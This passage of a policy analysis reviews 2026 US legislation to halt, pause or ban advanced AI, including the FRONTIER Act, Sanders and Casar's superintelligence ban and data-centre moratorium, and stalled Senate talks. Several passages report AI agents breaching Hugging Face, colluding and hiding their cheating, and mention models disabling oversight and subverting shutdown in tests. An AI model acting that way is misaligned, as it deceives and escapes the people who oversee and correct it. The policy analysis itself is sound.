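### One official's decision

The secretary would control almost every step before a case reached court. The secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security, but would appoint that person and could ignore the advice. The secretary would issue the order, choose the hearing officer and decide on renewals. A secretary who wanted to hurt or favour a particular company would therefore meet little independent resistance in the first six weeks.

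The bill's main safeguard against this is disclosure. The developer gets the evidence, and Congress gets every order within three days, along with the secretary's reasons if the order was issued without notice. The secretary must publish final orders and renewals, but not provisional orders, and may redact secrets. These duties would not stop a bad order, but they would make a false explanation riskier, because the developer, members of Congress and eventually a judge could compare it with the evidence.

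The opposite danger is that the secretary does nothing. An assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it for "consideration", but the secretary does not have to reply or act. The twice-yearly reports to Congress must list orders issued, renewed, lifted and lapsed, but are not expressly required to mention referrals the secretary turned down. Bullock observed that Lutnick had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. Requiring the secretary to explain each refusal to Congress within a few days would make warnings harder to ignore.

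Assessors would also have reason to stay quiet, because developers would hire and pay them. The government could revoke an assessor's licence if models the assessor had approved proved inadequately safe, which would seriously threaten its business. But victims could sue an assessor only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The bill still does not clearly require developers to carry out an assessor's recommendations, so a model whose risks outweighed its benefits could stay on sale as long as the danger was not imminent.

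### Penalties and the end of improvised halts

Anyone bound by an emergency order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million for each violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A company at the bottom of the very large tier, with $5 billion in revenue over three years, takes in about $4.6 million a day, so it would lose money by defying an order. For a company with ten times that revenue, the criminal penalties might be the stronger deterrent. People who wilfully broke an order, or directed others to break it, could go to prison for up to ten years and be fined up to $1 million for each violation.

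The attorney general could also ask the court to enforce the order. The judge would have to grant an injunction if someone had violated the order or was about to, even without the usual proof that money could not repair the harm. The company could not dispute the validity of a final order in the enforcement case, and would have to obey it first and challenge it separately.

In return, the bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If an official used another law for that purpose, the restriction would be unenforceable and the developer could sue immediately. This is one of the bill's best features because it would prevent the government from avoiding the hearing, the deadlines and the written finding.

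The clause might not have prevented the June letter to Anthropic. It applies to actions based wholly or substantially on imminent catastrophic risk, and Lutnick's stated concern was that foreign military intelligence services might exploit the models. The department could argue that this was an ordinary export-control problem. A court could reject that argument if the real concern was a catastrophic cyberattack, but officials who feared a lesser danger could still send such letters.

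The clause could also interfere with the Kill Switch Act if Congress passed both bills unchanged. The clause overrides other laws that authorise a halt on these grounds unless they expressly refer to it, and the Kill Switch Act does not. Homeland Security might then lose its power in the most serious cases, where an incident has occurred and a catastrophe is imminent.

### Sponsors and status

The bill's text is dated 22 July 2026, and an earlier draft is dated June. Obernolte introduced the bill on a Thursday, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. That was evidently 23 July, the day the Kill Switch Act was introduced. The five original cosponsors were Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Trahan, Peters and Suhas Subramanyam, all of whom had also joined in releasing the June draft.

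ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers had thought that draft unlikely to get out of committee because some companies and members of Congress opposed it. The July bill removed one large source of opposition by narrowing preemption, but it gave the Commerce Department a power the White House had not requested. The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed it as pending before Energy and Commerce, while senators were working on a separate draft.

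## Bills to ban or pause advanced AI outright, 2026

In 2026 Sanders proposed two bills that would immediately stop large parts of AI development and let them resume only with permission. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would leave a model running until an official found a danger in it. Sanders's first bill, in March, would freeze the construction of AI data centres. The second, which he and Casar introduced in September, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on all large models until a new federal department had written rules for them.

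### The data centre moratorium

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in the Senate on 25 March 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the House version on 24 June, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

The Senate bill would ban anyone from starting or continuing to build an AI data centre, or upgrading an existing one, from the day it became law. It defines an AI data centre in two ways. The first definition covers any connected site under common control that develops or runs AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. The second covers any site, whatever its purpose, that can draw more than 20 megawatts and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid. A liquid-cooled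 supercomputer used only for weather forecasting could therefore qualify.

A 20-megawatt site is large enough to warrant concern. If an H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the site could power roughly 14,000 of them. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips would perform 10^26 operations in about seven months.

In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the sponsors called the bill a "reasonable pause to the development of AI". The bill has no rule against training or releasing a model, but it would slow AI by limiting the supply of computing power. Developers get more capable models partly by using more computation, which takes more chips, buildings and electricity. If they couldn't build more data centres, they would have to run their existing chips for longer or take chips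 away from paying customers. They probably couldn't swap old chips for faster ones, because the bill counts equipment and server racks as part of the data centre, so new chips would look like an upgrade.

A halt on building new data centres would work slowly, because companies could keep using the ones they had, and better training methods would keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. A model that was already dangerous would stay in use. The advantage is that inspectors can see a building site, and nobody has to judge what a model can do.

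To keep companies from responding by building abroad, the bill orders the commerce secretary to ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres or large-scale AI work to any country without laws comparable to those the bill demands from Congress. Few countries, if any, have such laws, so the ban would probably cover close allies as well as China at first.

The moratorium would last until Congress enacted laws ensuring that:

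- the government reviews AI products and approves them before release;
- workers share in the economic gains from AI, with policies to prevent job losses and spread the companies' wealth;
- new data centres don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and can be rejected by the communities they affect.

One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. Only the first condition is mainly about the safety of models. Even if Congress created an excellent licensing system, the moratorium on construction would continue until lawmakers also settled labour, energy and tax questions that have divided the parties for decades.

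A later Congress could repeal the moratorium with an ordinary law, even if the other conditions had not been met. But repeal would usually need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators could keep the moratorium in place.

Enforcement is weak. The energy secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and refuse future permits to builders who broke the rules, but the bill sets no fine or prison term for illegal construction. The secretary would publish a quarterly report on every AI data centre, including its water use, noise and wages, but would not have to report which models it trains.

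The bill's findings quote Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, as willing to support a slowdown, but both said other countries would have to slow down too. The moratorium has no such condition, so the quotations support it less than the sponsors suggest. According to an Associated Press report carried by WRTV, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), the measure was unlikely to advance in either chamber.

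### The definition of superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would apply to the models themselves. Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 the next day, according to *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

The sponsors narrowed their definition in the three weeks between announcing the plan and introducing the bill. The 3 September summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that matched or exceeded human cognitive abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The sponsors' statement on introduction, reposted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed human abilities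 "across most domains" and does not mention easy modification.

The new wording is less likely to ban ordinary products, but it drops the modification clause, so a company could keep a model just below the legal threshold while knowing that a week's work would take it over. Developers often make a finished model much more capable by giving it better tools or letting many copies work together.

A system also counts as superintelligence if it has "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity", including by overthrowing the federal government. A specialised system that could design and spread a devastating pathogen might therefore be illegal even if it was useless at most other work. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill required a system to have all three listed characteristics to meet its definition, which it used only for planning.

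In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, released by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office on 3 September, the sponsors had also described the ban as covering systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". That wording could have outlawed existing models, since some have tried to disable their oversight in controlled tests. The later statement lists subverting shutdown commands among the abilities that the new department would make developers remove.

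### The pause and how it would end

The permanent ban covers only superintelligence. A separate pause would cover "advanced" AI, generally any system trained with at least 10^25 operations, as The Standard reported. That threshold is a tenth of the usual one in the other bills, and lower than most outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute. The cluster of 25,000 H100 chips from the earlier example would reach it in under 12 days, for about $14 million. The new department's secretary would adjust the threshold every year.

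During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, and companies could not deploy unreleased ones. Models already on the market could apparently stay there, but the ban on modification could make them harder to fix. If researchers found a new way around a model's safeguards, its developer could add a small separate classifier, as Anthropic did with Fable in June, but could not retrain the model to refuse the requests unless the law made an exception for safety repairs. A hospital could not adapt a large open-weight model to its own records until the pause ended.

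The pause would last until the Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules, with no fixed end date. "Fully staffed" is a poor legal test because government departments always have vacancies. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it by declaring the department complete and issuing weak rules. Even a willing president would need time to set up the department. The Department of Homeland Security opened about two months after its founding law was enacted in 2002, but it took over existing agencies and their staff.

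Congress could have written a clearer condition, such as the publication of specific rules, and set a deadline after which the pause would lapse unless Congress extended it. That would leave less room for manipulation, although a hostile administration could wait for the pause to lapse.

After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill would therefore become a licensing law much like the one Altman described in 2023, except that the industry would stop while the government built the licensing agency.

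### The department's powers

The new department would have cabinet rank and take advice from a board of AI experts. It would monitor frontier systems from training onwards and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as unauthorised cyberattacks. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, a power that the FRONTIER Act does not include.

Removing a capability is harder than the sponsors' summary suggests. Current methods often suppress an ability without erasing it, and a little further training can bring it back. The department also could not be sure of destroying a model if someone had published or stolen its weights.

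The summaries mention no hearing or appeal. A company that was refused approval after the pause could probably sue under general administrative law. But during the pause there would be no individual decision for a judge to review, so a developer would have to argue that the pause did not cover it or that Congress had violated the Constitution.

### Prison and dissolution

People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk, so an honest mistake about a model's abilities would not be a crime. An engineer who continued after seeing worrying test results might be guilty.

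Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. Federal racketeering law already lets courts dissolve an enterprise. The threat is credible against a company that makes only AI models, but less so against Google, because dissolving it would also end services such as email and search that millions of people use. The sponsors' summaries mention no smaller penalty for companies, which could leave prosecutors to choose between dissolving a company and not punishing it at all.

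### Would the ban catch a model that speeds up AI research?

Suppose a developer has a model that writes most of its code, runs experiments and suggests improvements to the next model, while human researchers choose the goals and approve the large training runs. The model outperforms the average adult at programming, translation and law exams, but the best human researchers are still better at judging which ideas to pursue.

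Under the definition of 3 September, this model might already be illegal, because it matches an average person on a broad range of tasks and the summary did not specify whose performance counted. Under the later definition, its status depends on whom it is compared with. It doesn't exceed the best experts in most fields, but a prosecutor could argue that it exceeds ordinary people in most of them. Speeding up AI research wouldn't meet this definition on its own, because that is only one field. The model wouldn't meet the second test, because there is no sign that it could destroy or disempower humanity.

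According to The Standard, the bill would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence, which might include the model in this example. Read broadly, those words could also cover ordinary coding assistants and perhaps chip-design software. Casar described a narrower target in the sponsors' statement, the capacity for AI to develop new AI "instead of humans". On a press call he said the bill was aimed at recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* explains as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. The model in this example still depends on human researchers, so a rule that followed Casar's description would not cover it.

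On the most reasonable reading, the permanent ban would not yet cover this model, but the pause would if its training had used more than 10^25 operations. Its developer could then not modify it, release it if it was still internal, or use it to train a large successor. The reported terms do not clearly stop staff from using an existing model to write code or plan experiments, so the research could continue on paper and in smaller models.

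### Khanna's planned bill

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, planned a bill called the Human Control Over AI Act, which would bar models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist. By December 2026 there was no report that he had introduced it.

A threshold based on self-improvement avoids having to compare a model with people in every field, but self-improvement comes in degrees. A model may write code that a researcher asked for, choose and run its own experiments, or train a successor without anyone's approval. Setting the threshold at the first stage would ban coding tools that developers already rely on. Setting it at the last might come too late, because the model would already have the ability the law was meant to prevent. The middle stage looks like the best place for a legal line, because an inspector could check a company's records to see who chose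 the experiments and who approved them. Congress would also have to decide who judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

### The argument for acting in advance

Sanders compared AI companies to drivers racing towards a cliff, who should brake and not just ease off the accelerator. The reasoning is that a power to stop a dangerous model works only if someone notices the danger while the model can still be stopped. If a system can hide its intentions, copy itself and resist shutdown, a government that waits for evidence may get it only after losing control of the system. No one can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government by letting it try.

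The sponsors relied heavily on the breach of Hugging Face. They quoted messages between the agents, including "We should obey collective". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the agents also tried to hide their cheating and coordination. The sponsors said OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to discover the breach. It took nine days, which is still a long time for a company to overlook an attack by its own agents. The incident is good evidence that developers can lose control of today's models and fail to notice, but it is weaker evidence for a ban on superintelligence, since the agents that caused it fell far short of the bill's definition.

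The sponsors also pointed to promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. Companies can abandon such promises when a competitor gets ahead, but a law would bind all American developers. Some employees of AI companies wanted such a law. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, said the "most likely outcome" of the current path was an existential catastrophe, according to the Los Angeles Times. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill because he thought superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly.

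### Definition, enforcement and foreign competition

A criminal law has to be clear about what it forbids, and "most domains" leaves unclear which domains count and which humans a developer should compare its model with. A court could refuse to enforce a definition that vague. Supporters can answer that Congress often sets a broad standard and lets an agency fill in the details, and that the department could publish tests before any model came close to meeting the definition. This is a fair reply for approvals and company rules, but it is less convincing for prison sentences, because the ban would apply before the tests existed. Congress could delay the criminal penalties until the department had published the tests.

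A pause is easier to enforce on the largest training runs than on those just below them. A run of 10^26 operations needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which officials can trace. But about 800 H100 chips could perform 10^25 operations in a year, using little more than one megawatt. Many companies and universities could do that, and so could foreign groups renting chips under false names. The low threshold makes it harder to evade the pause by training slightly smaller models, but it also gives inspectors far more places to watch. Reports of chip sales, like those in the Center for AI Policy's 2025 act, would help inspectors.

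President Trump opposed strong regulation of AI. The day before the bill's introduction, he told the United Nations General Assembly, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to Common Dreams. He had earlier written that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", WLRN reported. An indefinite pause would hurt companies that had borrowed heavily to pay for their next models, although they could keep selling their existing ones.

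Other critics worried that China would keep developing advanced AI while American companies stopped. To address this, the bill would make international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls official American policy. Export controls could slow Chinese developers, but the American ban would start immediately, while an international agreement might take years or never be reached.

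Casar replied that nobody anywhere should build AI too powerful for humans to control. This is a good argument for the permanent ban, because a country gains nothing by being first to build a system it can't control. It is a weaker argument for the pause, because the pause also covers large models that don't pose this danger, and a rival that kept improving them could gain commercial and military advantages. Congress could keep the ban unconditional but make a long pause depend on similar limits abroad, roughly the condition Hassabis and Amodei attached to their support.

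## The Senate negotiations and the fate of the bills, September to December 2026

Sanders and Casar's ban had little chance in a Republican Congress. In September, Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were still writing the AI safety bill most likely to pass in 2026. By the end of the month, their talks had stopped and Cruz had blocked a Democratic alternative on the Senate floor. The heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on the day Cruz blocked the alternative.

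### The negotiators' draft

The three senators had not published their draft when Reuters described it on 11 September. Its reporter relied on two Senate aides, a person familiar with the talks and a lobbyist involved in them (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The terms below therefore come from those four people's accounts, and the senators could have changed any of the terms later.

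The draft would have let the government block the release of certain models judged unsafe, and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. The senators were still discussing how much power the government should have. They may not have settled who would judge a model, what "unsafe" meant, or whether the model would stay off the market while a court heard the case. The power as described covered only release, so it would not have applied to training runs or to models that companies used only internally.

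The bill would have applied to models with the most advanced capabilities. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models, but did not report a compute threshold or other test for which models were covered.

The draft also included a duty of care, a legal obligation to take precautions against harming others. Developers would have had to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The power to block a release would have mattered most when a company pursued that aim in good faith and still produced a dangerous model. The duty might have worked better against a careless company whose model had already reached customers. Its value would have depended on who could enforce it and what the penalty was, but the aides were not reported to have described either.

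In exchange for these federal rules, the draft would have overridden state AI laws, though it is unclear from Stan's account which ones. A clause limited to state rules on catastrophic risk would resemble the one in the FRONTIER Act, while a broader clause could also have displaced state protections for children or workers.

Few of the negotiators' own statements are on record. Cruz wrote on X that he, Klobuchar and Thune were working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. A bill limited to those threats would have been narrower than the Romney group's, which also covered cyber and chemical weapons, and would not have covered the kind of failure that let OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

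### How the talks stalled

Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. Within about a day, senators were disagreeing over how far the bill should go, according to Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had already raised concerns on X. She was not one of the three negotiators, but her committee would have had to approve the bill.

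One dispute was over who would run the safety tests, and Klobuchar wanted government experts involved. The choice matters for the power to halt a model because whoever runs the tests largely decides what evidence an official has when a company wants to release one. Private assessors could start sooner than a new government laboratory, but the developers might be paying them.

On 16 September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen set out its minimum terms in a letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026). The groups wanted the government to set binding safety standards, and independent evaluators to examine models before companies deployed them to customers or used them internally. They also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws. This demand conflicted with the draft, so the negotiators could not satisfy both these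 groups and the Republicans who wanted a single national rule.

Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed on 29 September that the talks had stalled and that the committee would not act before the election, Everett and Gold reported. "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz said. He said the senators had no bipartisan agreement on the bill and any markup would have to wait for the lame duck session.

### Kennedy's emergency button

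With no committee bill coming, two senators tried to pass their own bills by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection defeats. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried first, on 16 September. His AI Emergency Button Act would have required anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build a kill switch, but the company would have decided when to use it. That made it weaker than the AI Kill Switch Act, under which the secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown.

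Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, warning that an open-ended requirement might cover search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis", according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A definition limited to frontier models would address most of these concerns. Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, but Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause more delay.

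Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill would certainly be impossible before the midterms and likely impossible in the lame duck session too. He thought only his own proposal could pass soon.

### Warner's AI Safety Board

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the other attempt on 29 September. His bill was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. It did not yet have a number. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) described its main terms:

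- an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls for AI developers;
- frontier developers would give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release;
- they would put safety plans in place;
- they would report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

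Roll Call's account mentions no power to stop a release. The word "enforceable" doesn't show whether the board would have one, because a standard can be enforced in several ways. Suppose a company gives the board access to a model 45 days before its planned release, and the board's testers find during that time that the model breaks a security standard. If the board can forbid the release or ask a judge to do so, the 45 days work like the review period in the Romney group's bill, which is twice as long. If it can only impose a fine afterwards, the company can release the model on schedule and pay the fine.

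Warner's earlier Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061) relied on fines. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers would have had to give the National Security Agency a model's weights and details of how it runs at least 21 days before putting it on the market, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Those that failed to comply would have been fined at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. At that minimum, keeping a model on sale for a year would have cost $36.5 million, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue.

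The July text from Senator Warner's office (2026) defines a frontier model by its abilities, without a compute threshold. It covers any model that performs, or could be modified to perform, very well at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy, or public health or safety. This definition would cover a small, dangerous biology model that falls below the 10^26 threshold. But a developer may not know whether the law covers its model until someone has tested it, which is awkward because the duty to hand the model over begins 21 days before release.

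Warner told the Senate that he had "pared down" the September bill as far as possible. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether companies preparing for the largest stock market launches in history would put safety ahead of profit. He wanted the Senate to return to Washington if AI caused a catastrophe before the election, and otherwise to take up the issue in the lame duck session.

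### Cruz's objection

Cruz objected because he thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He said federal standards had to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and he described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. He also objected to legislating "hastily or in a closed manner".

The complaint about haste was reasonable, since unanimous consent would have passed a bill without a committee vote, amendments or much debate. But Cruz controlled the committee that could have debated, amended and voted on the bill. He had cancelled a markup scheduled before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

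Cruz was not reported to have explained what the judges he called for would do, but a draft that Anthropic was promoting shows one possibility. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, which cited Politico, independent evaluators would report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would have to take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to halt the model's release. No other agency could order a halt. The danger would have to involve at least $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or injured, which is close to the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

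Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the secretary could halt a model first, and the developer might have to wait 45 days before bringing an ordinary legal challenge. Anthropic's version would largely prevent the baseless six-week halt that the House bill allows, but the developer could release the model while the department prepared its case. Judges can act within hours on a request for a temporary order, so the delay need not be long if the department already has good evidence. The delay would be more serious if officials had only an evaluator's warning and needed time to check it.

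After its experience in June, Anthropic had an obvious interest in making a halt harder to obtain. Still, requiring a judge's approval before a halt would answer part of Cruz's objection without leaving the decision to the company.

### The White House accord

Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill as Trump prepared to have lunch with AI executives at the White House. The document released later that day was called a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Roll Call. AP listed the signatories as Trump, Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia.

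The voluntary accord makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety. An auditor could warn a company about a model, but the reported terms give no official the power to halt it. The signatories agreed that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Trump was less open to it. He promised that day never to "stifle the growth" of AI, which he expected to matter more than the industrial revolution, according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. He praised self-regulation, and when asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." He also said the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation. Those agencies can investigate a crime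 after it happens, but they have no general power to keep a dangerous model off the market.

Trump's administration had been willing to restrict models in June, when the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to take two offline. So in September he was opposing general rules that would bind the industry in advance, rather than all government interference with models. Without such rules, his officials remained free to decide case by case.

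The accord's supporters could cite OpenAI's decision the day before to cancel the release of its newest model because it had not met the company's safety standards, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*. The decision is evidence that a company can stop itself, even at considerable cost. It is weaker evidence that a company would do so if it doubted the danger or feared losing to a rival, which is when Congress would need a halt power.

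House Speaker Mike Johnson attended the lunch and promised only that Congress would "continue to assess and further deliberate". The day before, he had rejected a moratorium and warned that heavy regulation would make the US lose the race to China, according to The Standard's *AI bosses head to White House as safety pressure builds*. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said the meeting would be "an utter failure" unless it produced real guardrails.

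### The lame duck session

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, but Republicans kept control until January. By 4 December, several AI bills and discussion drafts, some bipartisan, had been circulating in the Capitol for weeks. AP reported that the leading ideas were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, incident reports, transparency and a requirement that companies keep a kill switch. None of these would by itself let the federal government order a company to stop a model.

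The annual defence bill was the best remaining vehicle because Congress nearly always passes it, and a president who dislikes one clause has to accept it or veto the whole bill. In November a scandal at Nvidia led members of both parties to seek tighter export controls on AI chips in the bill, and both Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, supported adding some. Lau and colleagues named four chip bills whose provisions lawmakers were trying to include. One would permanently bar Chinese buyers from purchasing the most advanced chips or using them remotely.

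Lau and colleagues mention no attempt to add a power to halt AI models, though lawmakers were still revising the language. The chip provisions could slow a Chinese developer, but they would not let an official stop an American company from training or releasing any model.

### Why no halt bill passed

Paul's and Cruz's objections are the clearest causes of failure, because each defeated a particular bill on a particular day. Those objections don't explain why the three negotiators failed to finish their own bill.

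Preemption of state laws is the best-documented disagreement. Cruz insisted that the bill address those laws and the coalition of advocacy groups that it leave them in place, and AP reported in December that lawmakers still had not agreed. But Cruz blamed the standstill on a lack of agreement about the bill as a whole, and the dispute over testing was also unresolved. People outside the talks cannot tell whether a compromise on state laws would have ended the standstill.

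Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the September recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026), but the House left anyway and the Senate followed about two weeks later. After that, no bill could become law before the election. Before its recess, the Senate passed two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, so a shortage of time does not explain why the AI bills failed there.

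There is less evidence that rivalry between committees mattered. Cruz's power over the Commerce Committee's agenda clearly mattered, since he cancelled the summer markup and any new one depended on him to call it. The open fight over which committees should handle AI concerned the next Congress, and there is no report that it stopped a bill in this one.

Trump's influence is harder to measure. His hostility to binding rules was public, and Republican leaders had reason to avoid spending weeks on a bill he might veto. Yet no halt bill reached him, and neither Cruz nor Paul was reported to have cited him when objecting. The idea that the White House arranged the accord to head off legislation is also only a guess. The industry was divided over a law, with Anthropic lobbying for one while Huang and Zuckerberg played down the danger of runaway AI.

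### The 120th Congress

Sponsors will have to reintroduce S. 2938, Warner's bills, the AI Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act and both of Sanders's bills if Congress has not enacted them by January 2027. The Senate negotiators can reuse their draft but will need a new agreement.

Trahan was already reworking the FRONTIER Act in November and might advance it without Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who had not accepted the changes. According to Politico, as cited by Lau and colleagues, the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, expand incident reporting, and add audits for recursive self-improvement. The change on state laws would please the advocacy groups that wrote to the Senate, but it would remove the bill's main appeal to Republicans like Cruz.

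Cantwell could return as chair of the Commerce Committee, which she led until 2025. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, the framework she released on 7 October would have NIST write safety standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, including through loss of control or agents escaping a test. Independent auditors would check that developers met federal safeguards before release. MeriTalk's summary includes no power to order a model stopped, but the framework could still work as a form of licensing if Cantwell wrote the bill so that a failed audit blocked release.

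Democrats also disagreed about which committee should write the law. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee (a special committee for one subject), and Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted a joint committee of both chambers. Ron Wyden, the incoming Finance Committee chairman, asked for specifics. Cruz said that taking AI away from the existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV. In the House, Jeffries had not ruled out a select committee, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their authority. Schumer, who defeated Van Hollen for the Senate leadership on 1 December, had not taken a position.

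A single committee could reconcile provisions on emergency orders, testing and preemption in one bill. In 2026 no House committee had both the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act before it, so none had to resolve the conflict between their emergency powers. But a new committee would need staff and rules, and unless the chamber gave it authority to report legislation, its bill would still have to go through the existing committees.

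Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. They can pass a halt bill in the House without Republican votes, but they will need at least four Republicans to end debate in the Senate. If Trump vetoes the bill and every member votes, an override will take 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 30 in the House.

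## The designs compared on one incident

Six of the designs cover the range from a review before release to a standing ban.

| Design | Who decides | Whom it covers | Trigger | Stage reached | Time limit on a halt | Court review | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (2024) | Under secretary of commerce for AI safety | Developers of general-purpose or weapons-related models above 10^26 operations | Insufficiently mitigated chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risk | Release | None | No clause; general administrative law | $1 million a day; 10 years in prison |
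| Model act (2024) | Panels of AI judges; in an emergency, the administrator or the president | Permits: high-concern systems. Emergency: the whole frontier industry | Permits: a poor score on the criteria. Emergency: a national security risk related to AI | Training, internal use, release and after release | Permit refusal: none. Presidential emergency: one year unless Congress extends it | Permits: appeal board, then courts. Emergency: general administrative law | 25 years in prison |
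| S. 2938 (2025) | Nobody can refuse a model; the energy secretary runs the tests | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Failure to take part in testing | Release and continued hosting | Until the developer takes part | No clause | At least $1 million a day, with no maximum |
| H.R. 9917, AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | Secretary of homeland security | Companies earning $500 million a year from a model that cost over $100 million in computing | An incident that has occurred outside testing | After release; probably internal use by companies that also sell a model | None | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days | $20 million a day |
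| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Secretary of commerce | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Training, internal use, release and after release | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | District court in Washington after a final order; only constitutional claims before | $10 million per violation per day; 10 years in prison |
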